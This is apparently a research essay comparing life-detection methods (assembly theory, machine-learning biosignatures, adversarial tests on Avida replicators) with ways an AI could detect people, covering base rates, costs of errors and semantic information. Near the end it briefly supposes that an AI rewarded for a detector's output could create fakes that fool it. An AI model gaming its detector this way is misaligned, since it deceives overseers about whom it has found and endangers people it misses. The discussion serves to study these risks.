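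*Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (Marshall, Mathis and colleagues, 2021) argues that only life makes molecules with a high assembly index in large numbers. Each step multiplies the possible products, so undirected chemistry should rarely make the same complicated molecule twice. In a simplified example where step *l* has *l*² equally likely products, the chance of getting one particular 15-step molecule is 1/(15!)², or about 1 in 10^24. In the paper's simulations, where some reactions were up to 10,000 times as likely as others, the chance was about 1 in 10^23 for molecules with an index between 15 and 20. Living things can make many copies of such molecules because their genes and enzymes direct the chemistry.

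The number of copies therefore matters as much as the index. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* combines the two in a formula for a whole sample:

*A* = Σ e^*a* × (*n* − 1)/*N*,

where *a* is the index of each kind of molecule, *n* is the number of copies and *N* is the total number of molecules. A molecule with only one copy adds nothing, since it could be a fluke. In a sample of 1,000 molecules, 100 copies of a molecule with an index of 5 add about 15, while 100 copies of one with an index of 15 add about 320,000.

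### Whisky, granite and a meteorite

Marshall and colleagues estimated the index of unknown molecules with a mass spectrometer, which can break molecules up and weigh the fragments. They first tested more than 100 molecules whose index they had calculated. Those with a higher index tended to produce more kinds of fragment, with a correlation of 0.89.

The team then tested mixtures, breaking up the 15 most abundant kinds of molecule in each. The biological samples included bacteria, yeast, beer and Scotch whisky. The lifeless samples included granite, quartz and the products of experiments that imitate chemistry on the early Earth. The team also analysed some samples without knowing what they were, among them a piece of the Murchison meteorite and biological material up to 14 million years old.

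Only material from living things scored above about 15. Some of that material scored lower, including some of the whisky and a sediment from a bay, so a low score doesn't rule out life. A high score could also come from technology, since chemists can make very complicated drugs.

The result is encouraging, but the team chose the threshold by looking at the samples it separates. The threshold needs testing on many more lifeless mixtures, especially ones that might score high.

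### Minerals above the threshold

Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, looked for such cases among minerals. Some minerals contain molecule-like clusters of atoms that probably assemble in water before the crystal forms. They calculated the assembly index of several clusters with two methods. The one used to set the threshold of 15 counts the first bond as a step and can miss the shortest route. The exact method usually gives a lower number, so they suggest an equivalent threshold of 13 or 14.

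| Mineral containing the cluster | Index by the original method | Exact index |
|---|---|---|
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

The clusters in ewingite and ilmajokite are above the threshold by either method. Ewingite forms where there is oxygen, which life may have supplied, but ilmajokite forms without biology.

Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, reply that their threshold comes from measurements on organic molecules with covalent bonds, whereas Hazen's values are theoretical. This is a fair defence of the 2021 experiment, since nobody has run the same test on these clusters. But the 2021 paper also said the method should work whatever elements life is made of, as long as it is made of molecules. That claim is too broad if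 the threshold holds only for organic chemistry.

The minerals also show a weakness in the argument from chance. Atoms in solution don't join at random, and their charges and sizes can make them form the same elaborate arrangement repeatedly.

### Is the index just compression?

A second objection is that computer scientists already had this measure. Compression programs shorten a file by storing a repeated passage once and referring back to it, much as the route to BANANA makes NA once and uses it twice. *On the Salient Limitations of the Methods of Assembly Theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão and colleagues, 2022) argues that the index is a version of this technique and does not substantially improve on existing measures. *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) relates the index to another compression problem, finding the shortest set of rules that generates a given string.

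*Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024) reanalyses the data from the 2021 experiment and finds that the index closely follows LZW, a common compression method. It argues that any quantity that rises with the number of fragments would have separated the samples equally well, given a suitable cut-off.

Assembly theorists answer that the assembly index can be measured in a molecule of unknown structure. *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry* (Rutter, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) also shows that the index differs from older scores of molecular complexity. Benzo(j)fluoranthene, a molecule of fused carbon rings found in meteorites, has a Bertz score of about 1,000, which is typical of molecules with an assembly index of 15. But its assembly index is only 6 because its structure repeats.

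They report that cut-offs on the older scores would give false positive rates of 17% to 32%. But they calculated these rates by treating the assembly index's classifications as correct, so the rates don't show that the index is better at detecting life. They also didn't compare it with LZW. The critics are probably right that the index is a kind of compression measure. That wouldn't stop it from detecting life, but it means the 2021 results are weak evidence for the theory behind it.

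### Learning the difference from examples

Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues (2023), in *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning*, used machine learning instead of a theory of complexity. They heated each sample until its molecules broke up, separated the fragments with a gas chromatograph and weighed them with a mass spectrometer. A program then learned which overall patterns were associated with life, without identifying individual compounds. It was correct about 90% of the time. The 134 samples included shells, human hair, coal and amber, according to NASA (2023), as well as meteorites and mixtures made in the laboratory.

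Several of the same researchers extended the method to very old rocks. Wong, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks*, analysed 406 samples and recorded each as a grid of 489,240 numbers. They used random forests, in which 1,000 decision trees each vote on a sample. If 650 trees vote for life, the sample scores 0.65.

They trained three versions, all with the same 77 lifeless samples, which were meteorites and laboratory products.

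| Biological samples used | Known samples classified correctly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Modern plants and animals | 171 of 174 (98%) | Called 34 of 49 samples of coal and fossil wood lifeless |
| Ancient rocks, including coal | 152 of 164 (93%) | Called 8 of the 77 lifeless samples biological |
| Ancient rocks, without coal | 148 of 166 (89%) | Called 18 of the 77 lifeless samples biological |

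The first version was not trained on any fossil material. Coal resembles neither a fresh leaf nor a meteorite, but the program had to give it one of the two labels, and usually gave it the wrong one.

For rocks of unknown origin, Wong and colleagues required a score of at least 0.60 from both the second and third versions. None of the samples known to be lifeless passed, but eleven of the ancient samples did, including two from a 3.33-billion-year-old rock in South Africa. Until then, the oldest known unambiguous traces of complex biological molecules were about 1.6 billion years old.

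None of the lifeless samples had spent billions of years buried on Earth, so the program might partly have learned to tell old rocks from meteorites. The simplest form of this worry is less likely because the second version classified 93% of rocks less than 541 million years old as biological, but only 47% of those more than 2.5 billion years old. Still, the strongest test would use ancient organic matter from Earth that is known to be lifeless, which is very hard to find.

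Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues (2025) built a similar classifier in *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples*. The same concern applies because their lifeless samples were meteorites and their biological samples came from Earth.

Machine learning can also help measure the assembly index. Some planned missions will carry simpler mass spectrometers than the one Marshall and colleagues used, so Rutter and colleagues trained a program to estimate the index from simpler data. Its error was a third of the best simple formula's. But in simulations, the error of their most accurate version more than doubled when the instrument's settings differed from those in training.

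### Programs that only looked alive

Nobody could check such a classifier's answers on another planet, so Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, tested one on artificial life, where the correct answers are known. They used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves and evolve. Each program is a string of instructions drawn from a set of 26, one for each letter of the alphabet. Earlier researchers had tried all 5.4 trillion possible programs of nine instructions and found exactly 36,171 that could replicate, about one in 150 million.

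Gupta and Adami trained a small neural network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of randomly chosen programs that could not replicate. They kept the rest for validation and testing. On 7,236 test programs, half of them replicators, the network made two mistakes, an accuracy of 99.97%.

They then tried to fool it:

1. Start with a program that is either random or one letter repeated nine times.
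2. Change one letter at random.
3. Keep the change if the network becomes more confident that the program is a replicator. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Repeat until the network has scored 300 programs.

They did this 1,560 times, half from each kind of start. The network's average confidence rose quickly:

| Programs scored | Random start | Repeated-letter start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 50 | 83% | 77% |
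| 100 | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 150 | 100% | 100% |

Every run ended with the network fully confident, but none of the final programs could replicate. Most differed from the nearest real replicator in three or four of their nine letters. Many runs ended at the same few strings, such as "yvwgwcwwb", which suggests that the network had learned roughly what replicators look like but not what makes them replicate.

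Other kinds of classifier had the same problem. Logistic regression, a support vector machine and a transformer all reached 100% average confidence without finding a single replicator. A random forest, which Wong and colleagues used, did somewhat better. In runs that started from repeated letters, its average confidence reached 41%, and 13% of the runs found a real replicator. In runs that started at random, its average confidence reached 75%, and 26% found one.

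### Why the network was so confident

Logistic regression is the easiest case to understand because it works like a linear probe, adding up points for each letter in each position. A search can pick the highest-scoring letter in each position, whether or not the letters work together as instructions. In training, the classifier only had to separate replicators from random strings, which are hardly ever near misses, so it didn't have to learn to tell a replicator from a good imitation.

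More generally, a classifier with two labels divides the whole space of possible inputs, including regions with no training examples. Its confidence depends on how far an input lies from the dividing line, and an input can be far from both the line and the training data. The classifier can therefore give a high-confidence label to something unlike any of its examples, and either label can be wrong, as happened with coal.

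The network wrongly accepted only two of the 3,618 test programs that could not replicate, but at that rate it would accept about three billion of all the possible programs, or roughly 80,000 for every real replicator. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, but replicators are so rare that even at a much lower error rate, false positives would far outnumber them.

The search overstates the danger for a single sample, because a rock on Mars hasn't been optimized to fool a detector. When Gupta and Adami accepted every change instead of only the helpful ones, the highest confidence in each run averaged 19% to 29%. But scientists who test many samples and announce the highest-scoring one are doing a mild version of the search, and an AI that plans to satisfy a detector of humans would do a much stronger one.

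Gupta and Adami also acknowledge that their experiment only suggests a weakness in real detectors of life, which analyze chemical spectra rather than strings of instructions. They propose trying to fool a classifier with the kind of data that Cleaves and colleagues used. Each sample in that data has thousands of measurements instead of nine letters, which leaves far more room for inputs unlike anything in the training set.

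## What agent detection can take from life detection

Astrobiology's standard definition of a biosignature refers to biological agency, but scientists are far from a quantitative account of what an agent is, as *Exoplanet Biosignatures* (2017) points out. Researchers in agent foundations are trying to supply that account. They have given much less thought to how an observer should weigh doubtful evidence, a problem astrobiologists have had to work out in detail.

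A few authors connect life detection and agent detection. *Substrate-Agnostic 3x* (2026), for example, argues for a single framework that covers signs of life, signs of technology and agents that reshape their surroundings. It compares what the fields study. There seems to be no published comparison of their methods, but one is easy to make from the existing proposals.

### The methods side by side

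| Element | In astrobiology | Agent proposals that have it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | A non-living process made the signal | Orseau and colleagues (a device), MacDermott and colleagues (blind guessing) | Zarncke's search for boundaries has no rival explanation |
| Prior | How common life is on such planets | Orseau and colleagues (equal odds), Kosoy and Oesterheld (simple goals are likelier) | None uses how common agents or people really are |
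| Context | The planet's star, age and temperature | Kosoy (the user is whoever was in the room) | Most tests treat every place alike |
| Independent evidence | A second, unrelated sign of life | Kosoy's sketch of a classifier for humans | The other tests rely on one kind of evidence |
| Staged confidence | The CoLD scale and similar procedures | PreDCA, which detects agents and then classifies them | No early stage checks whether the signal is real |
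| Unknown alternatives | A grade for how thoroughly anyone has looked | Kosoy and Appel, in part | The other tests ignore them |

Orseau and colleagues have the clearest null hypothesis, but it is so general that a rolling ball can be mistaken for an agent. Astrobiologists study specific lifeless things that resemble life, such as chemical gardens, one at a time. An agent detector would benefit from a similar collection, including rolling balls, curtains in a draught and robot vacuum cleaners. A detector meant to find humans also needs dogs in its collection, because something that isn't a device may still not be a person.

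In a search through a world model, agents and devices won't be about equally common among the candidates, so starting from equal odds can do harm.

### A million candidates

Twenty variables can form 1,048,576 different groups, nearly all of them meaningless. Suppose an AI tests 1,000,000 candidate structures, of which 100 are people. Its detector finds 99% of the people and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 candidates, so it reports 99 real people and 9,999 false ones. More than 99% of its reports are wrong, even though it is wrong about only 1% of the candidates. Arthur and colleagues warn astrobiologists against confusing these two error rates, a mistake statisticians call the base rate fallacy.

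The starting odds have just as large an effect on the agents-and-devices test. The ten-move walk to a balloon was about 28 times as likely for an agent as for a device, which gave a 97% probability of an agent when the two started at equal odds. If only one candidate in 10,000 were an agent, the same walk would give a probability of about 0.3%.

A second test can help enormously, but only if it makes different mistakes. The probability that both tests wrongly flag something is

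*P*(both flag it | not a person) = *P*(first flags it | not a person) × *P*(second flags it | first flags it, not a person).

If the tests are independent and equally good, the last factor is 1%. If instead 1,000 of the 9,999 false reports come from lifelike mannequins that every available test misclassifies as people, the last factor rises to about 11%.

| Tests that a candidate must pass | People found | False reports | Share of reports that are right |
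|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Two, independent | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Three, independent | 97 | 1 | 99% |
| Two, both fooled by mannequins | 98 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Three, all fooled by mannequins | 97 | 1,001 | 9% |

If the tests share a flaw, the third and later tests are nearly useless. Kipping considered a survey that looks for two different biosignatures on the same planets but rejected it because one unknown process could produce both.

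A search for boundaries, a test of behaviour and a probe may all rely on the same world model, so they may not be independent tests for people. If the model represents a poster of a man as a real man, it may also give him a boundary, predict that he will step aside, and activate the probe. A separately trained model would be a better check, and a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, would be better still.

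Requiring every test to agree also misses more people. The table assumes that each test misses only 1%. If each independently missed 20%, requiring all three to agree would miss 49 of the 100 people. Someone asleep may fail several tests at once. Multiplying likelihood ratios is safer than requiring agreement, because an uninformative test hardly changes the product.

### Context, stages and unknown causes

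An AI's confidence that it has seen a person should depend on where it is looking. Suppose a train's camera detects a person on one stretch of track in 10,000, and a human-shaped object that isn't a person on one in 100,000. A human shape on the track then has a 91% chance of being a person. In the clothes shop, where the odds were 1 to 99, the same shape was almost certainly a mannequin. People may be rarer on railway lines than in shops, but on railway lines they outnumber mannequins. Arthur and colleagues similarly recommend looking for life where non-living causes are unlikely.

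Among the agent proposals, Kosoy's superimitation makes the most use of context, though it controls the context instead of weighing it as evidence. Its setting is an otherwise empty room, which removes most possible false positives in advance.

Like the staged procedures, PreDCA works in order, finding agents before deciding which are human, although nobody has built the classifier for the second step. It has no step like the early levels of the CoLD scale, where scientists check that the signal is real. In the dispute over K2-18b, Stevenson and colleagues did such a check by regrouping the detector's pixels to see whether the supposed gas still showed up. Engineers could do something similar by retraining the world model from a different random starting point, giving it the same recording, and seeing whether it still represents a person in the same place.

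Agent researchers are ahead on at least one point. Meadows and colleagues report that participants in their workshop wanted scientists to state their assumptions about life detection explicitly. Kenton and colleagues had already done this for agents, listing five assumptions that a critic can challenge one by one.

Allowing for unknown alternatives is the hardest part to transfer. Orseau and colleagues assume that either an agent or a device can explain any behaviour, "and nothing else", although a fair die described their random path better than either did. Adding a third description that makes no particular prediction, and withholding judgement whenever it does better than the other two, would partly fix this. Kosoy and Appel's theory goes further, because a hypothesis can leave some processes completely unspecified, without assigning them probabilities. Astrobiologists might find this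 useful, since nobody can say how probable an undiscovered source of phosphine is.

Guessing an upper limit for unknown causes works less well. Kipping calculated how many planets astronomers would need for strong evidence of life, in the best case where every planet shows the signal:

| Assumed upper limit on how often other causes produce the signal | Planets needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 14 |
| 99% | 83 |
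| 99.9% | 461 |
| 99.99% | 2,165 |
| No limit | 12,366 |

It is hard to imagine an argument for 99.9% over 99.99%, yet the choice makes a survey nearly five times as large.

In most sciences, researchers would settle the matter with a control group, a set of cases where they know the effect is absent. Kipping argues that astronomers can't easily assemble one, because planets outside the habitable zone have different chemistry, so they may have different false positives, and some might have life anyway.

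Engineers can lock an empty building overnight and count how many people the detector falsely reports. In the example of a million candidates, half of the reports would be right if the detector wrongly flagged about one candidate in 10,000. If engineers tested it on 30,000 varied candidates that were not people and got no false reports, they could be about 95% confident that it wrongly flagged no more than one in 10,000. The result would cover only the kinds of object they tested, so a new model of humanoid robot would still be an alternative nobody had considered.

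### What each mistake costs

In 1906 the *New York Times* announced on its front page that there was life on Mars, based on canals that turned out not to exist. Such a mistake embarrasses scientists and may make the public doubt the next claim, but it does little other harm. Missing life on a distant planet also does little harm while astronomers are still looking for a first example.

An AI that has found one person still has to find the rest, and it may injure anyone it misses. False reports also take help away from real people. If an AI divides its help equally among everything its detector reports, the 99 real people in the first row of the table above get 1% of the help between them. With two independent tests, their share rises to about half.

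No single threshold suits both problems. Let *m* be the cost of missing a person and *f* the cost of treating something else as a person. An AI should treat a candidate as a person when the expected cost of ignoring it is higher, so when

*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*),

where *p* is the probability that the candidate is a person. The threshold depends on what the AI is about to do. With some invented but plausible costs:

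| Action | *m* / *f* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping to avoid a collision | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Calling an ambulance for a motionless figure | 20 | 5% |
| Giving away a dose of medicine that someone else needs | 1 | 50% |

A candidate that has passed one test has a probability of just under 1%, so the robot should avoid running into it but shouldn't call an ambulance. After two independent tests the probability is close to 50%, which is high enough for the ambulance and borderline for the medicine. This kind of staged confidence is more useful for an AI than the CoLD scale, because a robot in a corridor has to act before the evidence improves, whereas astronomers can delay an announcement.

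With the errors weighted this way, stopping for 9,999 false alarms is worth it to avoid hitting 99 people, but the owner of a robot with so low a threshold might well switch the precaution off. Uber had built a one-second delay into its test car's braking because of false alarms.

The thresholds also require trustworthy probabilities, which engineers can check by adding them up. If 100 people are in a building, the candidates' probabilities should total about 100. Even a 0.1% chance for each of a million candidates would total 1,000, which is ten times too high.

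### Where the parallel is weak

Bayes' rule is much more practical for finding humans than for finding aliens. Astrobiologists know of only one inhabited planet, but engineers can study billions of people to measure how often a test detects them and how common they are in a given place. Engineers don't have this advantage with emulated minds, because they have no examples to study.

An AI can also experiment on what it observes, whereas astronomers can't experiment on K2-18b. A robot can ask a motionless figure whether it is all right, and engineers can alter the AI's internal state and watch what changes.

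The parallel is weakest where someone is trying to deceive the detector, since nobody disguises lifeless planets as inhabited ones. People make mannequins, scarecrows and faked video calls so that others will take them for human, and they can improve a fake once they know how a detector works. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one ordinary object in 10,000, and half of its reports are right. If someone adds 1,000 dummies that fool it, the share of correct reports falls to 8%, and testing the detector in the empty building would not have revealed this weakness. An AI rewarded for its detector's output could produce such fakes itself, much as Gupta and Adami's search produced programs that only looked alive.

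Unlike Martian microbes, real agents, such as people who distrust a robot, may also avoid detection. Zarncke notes in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery* that agents sometimes have reasons not to be transparent, and that an agent might change its policy in response to the search, perhaps after the recording has ended.

### Scrambling what a system knows

Most fakes copy how people look or behave, so a test that depends on neither would be harder to fool. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose a measure for any physical system, "whether a rock, a hurricane, a bacterium, or a sample from an alien planet". Semantic information is the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs in order to go on existing. They measure it as follows:

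1. Choose a system, its surroundings and a period of time.
2. Choose a measure of viability, meaning how well the system continues to exist. They use negative entropy, which is high if the system stays within a narrow range of states.
3. Scramble the information by pairing each system with surroundings picked at random. In symbols, the joint distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) of system and surroundings becomes *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*).
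4. Let the scrambled and unscrambled versions run, and compare their viability at the end. The difference is the value of the information.
5. Repeat with partial scrambling. The least information that preserves the original viability is the amount of semantic information.

If we swap rocks between fields, they are no more likely to have crumbled a year later. If we move a hurricane to another patch of warm sea, it is about as strong an hour later. But if we move a bird that has hidden its winter food to another forest, it can't find the food and may starve. The hurricane is the most instructive case because it keeps its form by drawing energy from the sea, so a cruder test might classify it as alive. A flame on a fuse would presumably score low as well, since it would burn just as well on another fuse. So would a thermostat, since it lasts just as long when its reading is wrong.

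Kolchinsky and Wolpert work through an example with five places in a row. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and a simulated agent starts in the middle, knowing exactly where the food is. This information amounts to log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. The agent can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, in one of the three middle places or at the far right. These have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, so knowing which is true takes 1.37 bits, and about 59% of the agent's information is semantic. In a variant, the agent walks away from the food, and the value of its information is negative.

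Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, tried the idea on a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and heads for any food its sensor detects. They measured viability by expected lifetime and scrambled the information by making the forager aim badly. When its aim could be off by up to 22.5 degrees either way, each detection gave it 3 bits of information. They simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels. Up to a critical level, the noise made little or no difference, presumably because a forager that aims slightly wrong still passes close enough to collect the food. Beyond that level, its expected lifetime fell sharply. *Exo-Daisy World* (2024) applies the same theory to the whole biosphere of a model planet, where plants and climate affect each other.

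The measure is attractive for detecting people because it distinguishes information a system already holds from information it picks up later. A sleeping woman takes in very little, but she still knows where her kitchen is and who her doctor is. If we scrambled that knowledge, she would be no worse off after a minute but might be much worse off after a month. An AI that applied the measure over a long enough period could therefore recognize her, while a one-minute test of her behaviour could not.

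We might also use the theory to find agents in unlabelled data. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest searching for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information, but they leave this for future work. The search would face the base-rate problem again because it has so many candidates, and it would need a way to scramble what a person knows. Nobody can put Ann in a stranger's life to test how she copes, so the AI would have to simulate this in its world model and rely on the model's predictions.

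The results also depend on how viability is defined. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so if viability means low entropy, a system could turn from one into the other without losing viability. Defining viability as survival would still leave out most of what people care about. In another of their examples, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only one bit, the location of food, affects its survival. They call the other 1,000 bits meaningless, though for a person those bits might include a friend's favourite song. The measure could help an AI find Ann, but it would be a poor guide to what she wants.

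A single number may also be too coarse. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a set of measures to separate systems that merely organize themselves from those that maintain, reproduce or regulate themselves. Non-living vesicles that can reproduce, a slime mould and a nervous system should then get different profiles, and not all of them would have to count as agents. So far, the proposal is a proof of concept that lacks decisive experimental support.

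Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a lot of semantic information is necessary for life, though perhaps not sufficient. An AI should be wary of using this criterion to rule people out. A newborn baby or an unconscious patient survives largely because of what other people know about them, so scrambling the information they hold about their surroundings might make little difference. The framework can also measure information that flows the other way, such as what an artificial pancreas detects about its wearer's blood sugar. A care robot would need to include this kind of information, or it could miss the patients who depend on it most.
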